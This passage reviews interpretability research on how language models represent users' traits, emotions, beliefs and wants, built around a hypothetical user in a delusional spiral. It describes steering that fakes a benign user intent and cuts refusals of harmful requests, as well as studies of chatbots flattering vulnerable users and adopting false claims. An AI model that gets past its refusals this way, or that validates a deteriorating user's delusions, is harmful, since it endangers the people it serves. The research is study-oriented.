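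The descriptions also exposed a persistent mistake. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, which involved suicide and self-harm, the model answered in Russian. The only obvious hint of Russian was the user's mention of vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that point. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They traced the behaviour to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language.

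The descriptions often invent details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely mainly on themes that recur across many tokens. In all five conversations they examined, references to the eventual language appeared well before the model switched to it. A wrong idea about the user can evidently persist in a frontier model's activations before it shows in the reply.

### Belief Self-Distillation, step by step

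Belief Self-Distillation, which Holmov and colleagues introduced in 2026, is designed to read and rewrite the user model through the same small set of numbers. It uses two copies of one language model, a teacher and a student, and leaves the weights of both unchanged.

1. After a conversation c, the researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user. These cover 13 attributes, including gender, income, intent and emotional state. They vary the wording and the order of the options and average the results. For each attribute a, this gives a list of probabilities **b**_a(c), such as 80% for "university" and 20% for "school".
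2. The teacher reads the conversation. A matrix **A** compresses its activation at the last token, **h**_T, from 4,096 numbers to 128. The result is the user vector, **v** = **A** **h**_T.
3. The student receives a multiple-choice question but not the conversation. A second matrix, **B**, expands the user vector to full length and adds it to the student's activation: **h**′ = **h**_S + **B** **v**.
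4. Training adjusts **A** and **B** until the student's probabilities, **b̂**_a(c), match those from step 1.

The measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which sums over the possible answers i:

D(**b** ‖ **b̂**) = Σ b_i log(b_i / b̂_i)

If the target probabilities are 80% and 20% and the student gives 50% and 50%, the divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Because the student never sees the conversation, any information it has about this user must come from the 128 numbers.

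Holmov and colleagues read the user model by training linear probes on the user vector, **v**. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes scored 0.67 on the user vector and 0.70 on the full activation, so the compression lost little.

To change it, they take the difference between the average user vectors for two answers and add it through **B**. In Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78% of the model's answers about the user, compared with 21% for equally strong steering with raw activations and 13% for random vectors. The advantage was smaller in the other two models, with 51% against 38% in Qwen3-8B and 44% against 21% in OLMo-3-7B.

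In Llama, directions from the raw activations flipped few answers, while those written through **B** flipped most. This supports the earlier point that a model may use the information even when steering fails.

The 78% also counts only changes in multiple-choice answers about the user, using the steering strength that worked best for each pair of answers. There are only a few examples of changed free-form replies, such as a story with a different protagonist. The edits also flipped answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average, so an edit meant to change only the user's perceived distress might also change their perceived education or intent.

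The clearest effect on behaviour involved refusals. Holmov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests and edited its activations to shift the user's perceived intent from adversarial to benign, without changing the requests. Refusals fell from 98% to 62%. Adding random vectors lowered them to 87%, as did editing the user's perceived gender, so about 11 points of the fall could come from simply disturbing the activations. The remaining 25 points are evidence that the model's picture of the user affects whether it refuses.

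It is less certain that intent is the relevant part of that picture. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational style were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean identical directions), so the edit may have made the user seem generally friendly and trusting.

### Probes trained on explicit statements

Researchers trained most of the early probes on text in which users stated or strongly signalled a trait. Holmov and colleagues found that such probes transfer poorly to natural conversation. They built 15,000 prompts by putting a statement such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated task, then trained probes on the resulting activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.99 on new prompts of the same kind, but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34.

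Part of this fall could come from the change of labels, since the correct answer was the stated trait for explicit prompts but the model's own multiple-choice answer for natural conversations. A cut-off between answers that doesn't suit the new material could also contribute, but it can't explain the whole fall, because AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, also fell from 1.00 to 0.66. Probes trained on natural conversations reached an AUROC of 0.92 on that kind of conversation, and they also worked on the explicit prompts, with a macro-F1 of 0.72.

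Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes, which were also trained on explicit statements, did very well on names and jobs. But their test prompts were short and built around a single strong clue, such as a user giving the name Connor, while real conversations usually scatter fainter clues among other material. Choi and colleagues similarly found that linear probes trained on their synthetic data did worse than the decoder on other formats.

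### From lasting traits to passing states

These studies make it more plausible that a model encodes something about a user's distress, because they show that models infer traits nobody states and that changing an inferred trait can change the reply. Holmov and colleagues included emotional state among their 13 attributes, as neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited. It belonged to a group of eight attributes, and steering flipped answers about that group slightly more easily than answers about the demographic attributes.

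A good user model should retain fixed traits but update states as they change. If Ana mentions her age and says she slept six hours, the model should remember her age but replace the sleep figure when she later reports two hours. A probe could show excellent retention of fixed traits in a model that never updates its picture of a changing user, while a model that revises its picture quickly might forget her age. None of the trait studies tested this. Their conversations were mostly short, and Holmov and colleagues leave changes over longer interactions to future work.

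A model's default picture of the user may also matter. Holmov and colleagues decoded the average user vector in each of their three models, and each described a benign, emotionally neutral, middle-income European man. OLMo-3-7B classified the user as neutral in 82% of conversations. If evidence of a decline is faint, a model may stay close to that default. It could also classify Ana's increasing excitement as "excited" without encoding anything about illness. The six options include nothing like mania or delusion, so these questions could not show whether the model had encoded illness.

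Probes trained on explicit statements could mislead anyone studying spirals. A probe trained on sentences such as "I am losing touch with reality" might identify similar sentences almost perfectly and still give low readings throughout Ana's chat, even if the model had encoded her deterioration.

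## Do models register what the user is feeling?

Feelings change from one message to the next, so they are more like Ana's decline than age or gender is. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how a chatbot represents them. It examines Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a frontier model from Anthropic. The study focuses mainly on how emotion concepts shape the model's own behaviour, but several of its experiments are also relevant to the user's feelings.

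### Building the emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. The researchers told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and circumstances. In one "desperate" story, a man whose rent check has bounced takes his gaming console to a pawn shop, chewing his cheek until he tastes blood.

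They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations within each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If **m**_e is the average over all stories about emotion e, and **m** is the average across all the emotions, the raw emotion vector is

**v**_e = **m**_e − **m**

These raw vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To clean them, the researchers recorded activations on dialogues written to contain no emotion at all and found the directions along which those activations varied most, keeping enough of them to account for half the variance. Then they removed those directions, **u**_1 to **u**_K, from each emotion vector:

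**v**′_e = **v**_e − Σ (**v**_e · **u**_k) **u**_k

Suppose **v**_e is (3, 4) and neutral text varies only along (1, 0). The cleaned vector is (0, 4), so that variation no longer affects measurements along it. The researchers measure how strongly a new activation points along the cleaned vector, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The vectors also affect what the model writes. Adding one while the model completed the phrase "He feels" made the matching emotion word more likely.

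### Meaning or vocabulary?

Twelve test prompts described emotional situations without naming the emotion. One user had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice, and another's dog had died that morning. The researchers measured activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, and found that it was generally high for the intended emotion's vector.

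Leaving out the emotion word doesn't remove related words, a problem Keeman ran into with scenes of loss that contained words like "death". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much those related words reveal on their own. Barenholtz used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. Each story was represented by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order and requires no language model.

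Sofroniew and colleagues have not released their stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same instructions. The averages identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8% for random guessing. Even the static vectors for the 12 emotion names, with no training stories, were right 28% to 33% of the time. The two studies used different stories and different numbers of emotions, so their scores can't be compared directly. But decoding an emotion from stories like these is weak evidence that a model has gone beyond word associations.

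The better evidence comes from prompts that differ in almost nothing but a number. In one, the user writes "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the researchers vary X from a safe dose to a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the "afraid" reading rose with the dose and the "calm" reading fell. A high number is frightening only in relation to the drug, so the model has to connect the two. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test a case like this.

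A second Tylenol prompt is more relevant to Ana. The user feels "really great", says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" reading in the later layers was higher when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, and the difference was largest just before the reply. The user is equally cheerful in both versions, so Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the reading as the model's assessment of the situation, not as the emotion the user expressed.

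So a model can register danger even when the user seems to be in a good mood, at least when a single message mentions a well-known drug and an alarming dose. This also makes the vectors hard to use as a measure of the user's feelings, because a high "terrified" reading doesn't mean the user is terrified.

### The user's feeling or the assistant's tone?

In most of the early test prompts, the user's emotion and a suitable tone for the reply were similar, so a reading could reflect either. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts to separate the two. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency a coworker recommended. In another, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing to worry about.

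Readings at the punctuation mark ending the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with readings at the "Assistant" colon. The "loving" reading rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed. This is only partly reassuring, because strengthening the "loving" vector also makes the model more sycophantic.

They then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and took readings from those tokens too. Readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the reply's emotional tone, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The colon readings seem to reflect the tone the model is about to use. Since the researchers chose prompts where the user's and assistant's emotions should differ, the 0.11 figure would probably be higher in ordinary conversation, where an excited user often gets an excited answer.

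This makes it harder to find a summary of the user at the last position before the reply, because at that position these vectors mostly reflect the tone of the coming reply. A high "proud" reading there in Ana's chat might mean only that the model was about to congratulate her.

### The speaker and the other person

The user's emotion may still be available at that position, but along a different direction. To look for it, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, giving each speaker a randomly chosen emotion, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then computed vectors for each speaker's emotion, once during the person's turns and once during the assistant's, which gave four sets.

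The vectors for the person's emotion during the person's turns were very similar to those for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turns. Both sets are "present speaker" vectors because they capture the emotion of whoever is speaking. The other two sets, the "other speaker" vectors, capture the emotion of whoever is not speaking and also resembled each other. The present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, so a reading along one gives very little information about the other.

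Replacing the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced much the same vectors. The model apparently uses one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party, whoever the two characters are, with no special set for the user. While the model writes a reply, one would therefore look for the user's emotion along the other-speaker vectors. The original story vectors are closer to the present-speaker vectors, which is consistent with the story vectors reflecting the assistant's tone at the colon.

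The researchers also steered the model with the other-speaker vectors after a neutral greeting, "Hi, Claude." With the "afraid" vector, the model told the user they were safe. With "angry" it apologised, and with "nervous" it told the user not to worry. This is some evidence that the model uses its estimate of the other person's emotion to choose a response. But these are single examples, and several are barely coherent, such as the one for "surprised", in which the model welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership.

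The other-speaker vectors seem to combine the other person's feeling with a likely reaction to it. The vector for "the other speaker is angry" was closest to the present-speaker vectors for sorry, guilty and docile. For "the other speaker is afraid", the closest present-speaker vectors included valiant and vigilant, but also afraid itself. A probe for the user's fear could therefore be partly measuring the model's readiness to reassure.

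### The failed search for a lasting emotional state

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters for the text the model is processing or about to write, and they call the vectors "locally scoped". The vectors don't track a lasting mood, such as the sadness a person still feels while discussing the weather after getting terrible news.

Some emotional context does carry forward to later text. In one pair of prompts, a user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes the same anniversary party in identical words. The later layers still distinguished the two versions while processing that description, and the "happy" reading just before the reply was substantially higher for the good marriage. The comparison between Ana and Ben also uses identical final messages, but here the histories differ by one word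 in the previous sentence.

To look for something more durable, the researchers generated dialogues in which an introduction described a character's emotional state. The character then expressed the emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated. A single probe had to identify which of 15 emotions the character had been given, using activations from that character's turns. On the tenth of the dialogues that the researchers had held back for testing, it did far better than the 7% expected from guessing:

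| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

These scores, including the 83%, do not establish a lasting state. When the researchers ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents, the readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe may have learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues.

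The case closest to Ana's, an emotional character discussing a neutral topic, also had the lowest accuracy. And an introduction had described that character's state, which Ana's chat doesn't have.

The failure doesn't show that the model forgets how people feel. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the state could be encoded nonlinearly, in a form a linear probe can't read, or be implicit in the information that attention stores for earlier tokens. In the second case, the model could recall the state when needed without representing it continuously.

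Another of their experiments fits the second possibility. They wrote 16 short texts in which two people felt different emotions, followed by a sentence that referred to both people again. At a word such as "her", the model's later layers showed the emotion of the person it referred to, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had kept track of who felt what, and that information reappeared when the text referred to each person again.

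If emotional information works like this in a long chat, a researcher can learn almost nothing from a low distress reading taken while the user asks about a spreadsheet. The model may not have registered the distress, or it may have registered it but not be retrieving it at that moment. The researcher could try to distinguish these by adding a question about how the user is doing and checking whether the distress reading returns. But researchers don't yet know of a direction they could use to read a user's continuing emotional state at an arbitrary point in a conversation.

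The search did produce a more limited finding about concealed feelings. In one set of dialogues, a character named Cameron has lost a promotion to a less experienced colleague and privately feels desperate, but calmly tells a coworker that the promotion is a good fit for the department. Vectors computed from such dialogues responded to phrases like "I am not angry" where anger would be expected. Steering with these vectors tended to make characters deny their feelings.

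They therefore call these "emotion deflection" vectors, which seem to represent the act of covering up a feeling, not the feeling underneath. The vectors could still be useful with a user who keeps insisting that they are fine, but less so with someone who conceals nothing and feels marvellous. The vectors for positive emotions were also harder to interpret.

### A user who stops making sense

One transcript in the study comes closer to psychosis than the others. The user combines technical terms in ways that make no sense, asking the assistant to "sort the data by temporal coefficients" and complaining that an algorithm keeps returning "blue values instead of numerical". In its written reasoning, the model lists possible explanations, including disorganised thinking and symptoms that affect perception or communication.

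The "afraid" reading rose during this part of the reasoning, particularly at the mention of blue values. The "loving" reading became positive later, in the reasoning about patience and finding out what the person was working with. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as concern for the user's wellbeing followed by warmth.

The transcript shows that the model could suspect illness from the form of a message when the user had said nothing about being ill. The vectors add less evidence than they seem to, because the suspicion was already in the text and "afraid" describes a reaction to the user, not the user's condition. This is also a single example with a simulated user, and the researchers found it by looking through the transcripts with the strongest readings, so it can't show how often the model notices such things. Many people in delusional spirals write fluently, so their messages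 wouldn't give the model this cue.

### Probes for depression and distress

Studies of clinical distress in open-weight models are fewer and smaller. The most clinically careful is *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026). Its 51 excerpts came from six sources that clinicians use to assess depression, such as the PHQ-9 questionnaire. Two psychiatrists sorted them into three groups: mood, bodily symptoms such as poor sleep, and suicidality.

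In a pilot, one source stood out only because it was written in bullet points. The researchers therefore had another language model rewrite every text as plain prose about a third person. They then averaged the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B for each group of texts to get three symptom vectors. The vectors were almost parallel, so the researchers calculated which mix of the three came closest to each new passage's activations.

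They tested the vectors on 423 passages from a memoir of depression, a clinical handbook and Reddit. On each of the three scales, the passages with the matching label had the highest median score. Individual scores are hard to interpret, though. Passages about mood had a median of −0.08 on the mood scale and 0.85 on the suicidality scale, so an alarm set at 0.8 on that scale would flag at least half of them.

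Zhu and colleagues built a separate depression vector by contrasting the clinical excerpts with nine cheerful or uplifting ones. It distinguished the 423 depressive passages from 423 descriptions of happy moments with an AUROC of 0.789. Among the happy moments, "Their sore throat cleared up" scored highest for depression. Zhu and colleagues say that the score separates the two kinds of text overall but isn't reliable for a single excerpt. They report no text-only baseline, and Barenholtz's results suggest that simple word associations might also do well on this task.

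They also used the version of Gemma from before its assistant training, because safety training might distort how it represents depression. That makes sense for studying the concept, but users whose mental state is deteriorating talk to the trained version. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude kept much of its emotional pattern through assistant training. On emotionally challenging prompts, readings from before and after training had a correlation of 0.67. Results from the earlier version of a model may therefore partly carry over to the chatbot.

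Star and colleagues studied models trained as assistants, using probes to track distress through Reddit posts split into turns. In cross-validation, the probes classified distress into three levels with a macro-F1 of about 0.76. The researchers wanted to recover the model's own estimate of the user's distress, whether or not it matched human judgement. But the labels came from a different language model, so the 0.76 measures agreement with the other model's labels.

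The probes also read the last token of the conversation so far. If that position already carries the tone of the coming reply, as it does in Claude, the probes may have been partly detecting the reply. This could explain part of the link between high distress readings and fewer factual explanations.

Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) do include text-only baselines in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*. They rewrote each of 653 ambiguous requests for support in five ways, for example as a formal record or as a question about an institution's responsibilities. Seven small open-weight models answered, and probes predicted whether each answer was restrained or read a lot into the user's situation.

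A classifier given only words and word pairs from the prompts accounted for much of the signal. Even so, when the researchers trained the probes on all but one framing and tested them on the one left out, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two kinds of answer) was about 0.72 to 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These probes provide no direct evidence about distress, because they were trained to predict the style of the model's answer from activations at the end of that answer. The prompts also avoided explicit crisis language and direct statements of an intent to self-harm.

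*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 1,308 cases and found that they struggled to detect suicidal thoughts that users only hinted at. Those models are now old. The evidence is also behavioural, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model's activations contained the hint.

### Feeling well while becoming ill

A person's emotions don't always show whether they are mentally ill. Someone whose dog has just died is sad but healthy. Someone entering a manic episode may feel euphoric, full of energy and sure that everything finally makes sense, and may become distressed only later, when their money is gone or their family has left.

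Zhu and colleagues' depression vector has cheerful text at its opposite end, so Ana's week-five messages might well score as less depressed than her first ones. The 171 emotion words include "euphoric", "energized", "triumphant" and "paranoid", all states that occur in mania or psychosis, but not "manic" or "delusional". A high "euphoric" reading would fit both Ana and someone who had just got engaged.

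Ana's case is distinctive because her mood comes with other facts, such as two hours of sleep, no sense of needing more, and a secret that other people would want. The closest parallel is the cheerful Tylenol user, for whom the reading depended on a fact that didn't match the mood. A similar test for Ana would keep one happy message fixed and change only the number of hours she says she has slept. If the "afraid" reading rose as the hours fell, the model would be registering a warning sign that isn't apparent from her mood.

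## Do models misread what a troubled user believes and wants?

A chatbot could register Ana's good mood and lack of sleep and still represent her incorrectly in two other ways. It could treat her theory about the weather station as an established fact rather than as her belief. It could also assume that she wants encouragement when she would prefer a frank opinion.

### Keeping a belief apart from the truth

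Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs by telling them a story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Language models now pass many tests like this, and researchers have studied the models' internals to find out how.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, short stories followed by a statement. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and doesn't see a coworker swap it for almond milk. Noor therefore believes the statement that the pitcher contains oat milk, although it is false. They trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between positions. Probes on many heads accurately identified whether the statement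 was true in fact. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at identifying whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

Steering the model along a direction for "true for the character, false in fact" raised its accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy from 95% to 85% when the character's belief was true.

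*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) later traced how a larger model, Llama-3-70B, finds the answer. For example, the model reads a story in which Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and is then asked what Carla believes hers contains. As it reads, the model tags each character, container and drink by order of appearance, and stores the character and container tags at the drink's position. It uses the question to find the matching tags, which identify "the second drink", and then looks back to retrieve the word "coffee".

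The researchers found evidence for these two steps by copying activations between stories. They copied the last token's activations from a second story, in which Carla acts first and pours tea, into the original. Copying at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer from coffee to beer, the first drink in the original story. Copying after layer 56 changed the answer to tea. The middle layers therefore hold a pointer to a place in the text, and the later layers hold the word found there.

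So the model retrieves the belief when a question requires it. As with emotions, a probe may therefore find little about Ana's theory while she asks about something else.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep a person's belief separate from the truth. They used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." One small part of the activations holds the colour, and changing it affects answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. Another part, at the position of the question, determines which of the two colours the model gives. Copying that part from an unrelated sentence about a belief switched the answer to the colour Anna believes every time. Removing it from one model, OLMo-2-7B, cut correct answers about her belief from 96% to zero. When the prompt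 ended with "The cup is", without mentioning Anna or reality, the models gave the real colour at least 75% of the time.

The newest study, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), suggests that part of this machinery isn't specific to minds. It compared false beliefs with out-of-date photographs and with copied variables in Python code, which keep their old value when the original changes. In Qwen2.5-14B, mostly the same attention heads detected the mismatch in all three cases. Steering those heads with a direction computed from photographs changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than steering them with a direction computed from beliefs. The heads seem to signal that a stored version of something no longer matches the world.

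A model's ability to track what someone believes is also fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which irrelevant changes to a prompt disrupted a model's representation of someone else's belief but left its representation of the facts fairly stable.

These experiments make it plausible that a model can encode "Ana believes she has made a discovery" separately from "Ana has made a discovery". But each story states or describes the truth, so the model has something to compare the belief with. Ana narrates her own chat, where nothing indicates that the sensor is faulty and the chatbot calls her work remarkable. Any evidence against her theory has to come from what the model learned in training, such as facts about sensors or people who stop sleeping. None of these studies tested that situation, and Sahin and colleagues also didn't test a character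 whose beliefs change several times, as Ana's do.

### What models say a user wants

Cheng and colleagues studied models' assumptions about what users want, using "assumption" as shorthand without claiming that models have beliefs. They propose that chatbots flatter people partly because the chatbots overestimate how often people want reassurance and underestimate how often they want information.

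First they asked models to describe the three most likely "mental models" of a user, with a probability for each. One user regularly parked in spaces reserved for groups such as pregnant women and asked whether this was really a big deal. In one of its descriptions, GPT-4o said the user knew they might be in the wrong but wanted reassurance. Across questions about personal advice and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12% to 16% of responses. In a sample of ordinary chats, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

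Descriptions like these are hard to compare, so the researchers also had models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions. They expected six of these to go with more sycophancy and three with less. To check the scores, three people rated the same 90 prompts. For the largest models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-70B), the average AUROC against the human ratings was about 0.72, but it varied a lot between dimensions:

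| What the model scores | Expected effect on sycophancy | Agreement with people (AUROC, three largest models) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks emotional support | More | 0.90–0.92 |
| Seeks validation | More | 0.71–0.88 |
| Seeks belonging | More | 0.71–0.74 |
| Seeks companionship | More | 0.62–0.74 |
| Is right | More | 0.66–0.70 |
| Knows more about the situation than the model | More | 0.59–0.71 |
| Seeks information and guidance | Less | 0.79–0.88 |
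| Seeks an objective view | Less | 0.60–0.69 |
| Seeks practical help | Less | 0.59–0.67 |

Models and human raters agreed most on emotional support, which is often obvious from the wording. They agreed much less on whether the user is right or knows more than the model, the two dimensions that matter most when a user's beliefs are false. The raters were only readers and didn't know what the users actually wanted, so the AUROC of 0.72 measures how similarly models and people interpret a text.

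### From stated assumptions to activations

Cheng and colleagues averaged the model's activations over all the tokens of a prompt and trained a linear probe to predict each score from that average. Averaging gives less weight to the last position before the reply, where Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion readings mostly reflected the tone of the coming answer. On Llama-70B, the mean R² across scores was 0.64, and the R² for emotional support was 0.91. On the smaller Llama-8B, these values were 0.50 and 0.77. R² was lowest for whether the user is right and whether they want objectivity.

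The prompts came from six very different collections, so some of a probe's R² could come just from distinguishing trivia questions from relationship problems. The researchers therefore tested how well the probes separated high scores from low ones within each collection, and the average AUROC for Llama-70B was still 0.81 to 0.85. In another check, they added either "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" or the same sentence with "not" in it, and did the same for the other assumptions. All but two of the 63 probes gave significantly higher readings for the positive version.

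They then steered the models along the probe directions and had a language model rate the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of social sycophancy: emotional validation, indirectness, and acceptance of the user's framing (the premises behind the question). Strengthening the assumptions in the "more" group generally made replies more validating and less direct. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made replies less validating.

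The effect on framing was small. Strengthening the assumption that the user is right significantly increased acceptance of the user's premises with only three of the seven probes for that assumption. This is a serious limit for delusional spirals, because a chatbot that speaks less warmly to Ana but still accepts that her pressure readings contain a secret is still making the main error.

Steering towards "seeks an objective view" made replies less direct with nearly every probe, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that reducing this assumption makes a model more opinionated and therefore more direct. A chatbot giving an "objective" answer may list balanced considerations without ever telling the user they are wrong. Instructing a chatbot to be objective with Ana could fail in the same way.

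Steering on assumptions reduced answer quality less than steering directly on sycophancy. In the normal steering range, scores from a separate model that rates answers fell by about 10% at most, compared with more than 50% for direct steering. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the assumptions are a step on the way to sycophancy. In both this work and that of Holmov and colleagues, altering something in the model related to the user changed how the model treated them. Holmov and colleagues edited perceived intent, which changed how often a model refused harmful requests.

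### Wrong about the facts, without misreading the user

Steering the models' assumptions about the user had only weak and inconsistent effects on factual errors. One test used trivia questions to which the user added a wrong guess, and the other used questions from cancer patients or their relatives that contained a false belief about the disease. Strengthening the assumption that the user "seeks an objective view" made the models do worse on both. Cheng and colleagues note that changing an assumption about the user can't supply medical knowledge the model lacks.

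Models may also defer to users on facts because they treat a user's claim as evidence, as they would a claim from anyone else. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that this is often why models adopt a user's false claim. They gave four recent GPT and Claude models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from a user than from a neutral third party, but far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert.

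The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's wrong claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. This is hard to explain if the models were mainly trying to please the user.

Models that resist users' suggestions can also resist good evidence. In a test that included questions the models had first answered wrongly, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the credible source's 27% of the time, so it often rejected corrections it should have accepted. *Not One Belief* (2026) also found that, for short factual questions, almost all the effect comes from the answer a user states rather than the attitude they express.

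A model might therefore accept Ana's theory without misreading her. She has told it repeatedly that the sensor isn't the cause, and it may give those statements too much weight as evidence about the weather station. But the evidence for this comes from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from five weeks of conversation about a secret pattern, and it doesn't explain the praise. Spirals contain both flattery and agreement with false claims, and a wrong assumption about what the user wants explains the flattery better than the agreement.

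### Assumptions about users in real spirals

Cheng and colleagues also had the three largest models score eight real transcripts, each more than 500 turns long, from six users who had suffered severe psychological harm in delusional spirals. All three models gave higher scores to the group of assumptions expected to increase sycophancy than to the other group, particularly to assumptions about emotional support, belonging and companionship. As the conversations went on, the average score for the first group rose for GPT-4o and Gemini, with rank correlations above 0.65. For Llama-70B, the averages for both groups fell. The researchers suggest that Llama-70B may be worse at handling long conversations.

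All these scores came from prompting, so they show what a model writes when asked about the user. Its activations may contain something different when nobody asks. The researchers could probe only Llama-70B, because the internals of the other two models are private, and the upward trend appeared only in models they couldn't probe. Asking for the scores can also make the model's next reply more sycophantic, so the question itself may affect the result.

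The nine dimensions are also about what the user seeks, knows or has got right, and none of them measures whether the user is unwell. A model could give Ana a high score for wanting encouragement without encoding anything about mania.

A rising score may be accurate. Several of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed had drifted from ordinary tasks into emotional venting or role-play, so they may have wanted more support as time went on. Nobody compared the scores with what the six users wanted at the time. Ana may want to hear that her work is remarkable, and a model that encoded this correctly could still harm her by telling her so.

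The researchers repeated the exercise on 180 simulated conversations with an open-minded, suggestible user. Scores for emotional support, belonging and companionship rose in all three models. The score for seeking validation, the assumption most closely tied to their hypothesis, fell in Gemini and Llama-70B and showed no clear trend in GPT-4o. But all three models increasingly assumed that the user knew more about the situation than the model did. This would be dangerous with Ana, because a model that treats her as the expert has less reason to question her.

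### Asking a person and asking an AI

Cheng and colleagues suggest a reason models might overestimate users' desire for reassurance. Much of the text that models learn from is conversation between people, and someone who asks a friend "This headache is probably nothing, right?" is often hoping for comfort. The same person may expect information when asking a chatbot.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o generate questions that implicitly asked for reassurance, then reviewed them by hand. Crowdworkers judging what the asker was seeking in general chose comfort or encouragement over information 94% of the time, but when they imagined asking an AI, they expected comfort or encouragement only 58% of the time. For posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models scored these questions highly for seeking validation, averaging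 above 0.72.

Part of the gap could come from the two groups of crowdworkers answering slightly different questions, one about what another person was *seeking* and the other about what they themselves would *expect*. In a second experiment, people always judged the writer's intent, whether the text was described as a message or as a user's message to an AI. They again inferred more desire for information and practical help when the message was for an AI.

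Even so, most people in the first experiment expected comfort from an AI when a question hinted at a need for it, so a model that offers some reassurance isn't necessarily misreading them. The experiments also didn't vary what a model learned in training, so they can't show that human conversation caused its assumptions.

The gap may also be narrower for people whose mental state is deteriorating. The crowdworkers considered single questions, but someone who has talked to a chatbot for weeks and believes it is conscious may expect roughly what they would from a close friend.

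### A model that thinks badly of its users

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) found an exception to the prediction that models flatter more when they assume users have a stronger desire for validation. That prediction follows if assumptions about the user drive sycophancy. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on thousands of invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. Four sets of these documents described users as mostly wanting to help others, mostly wanting to exploit others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own, or simply getting tasks done.

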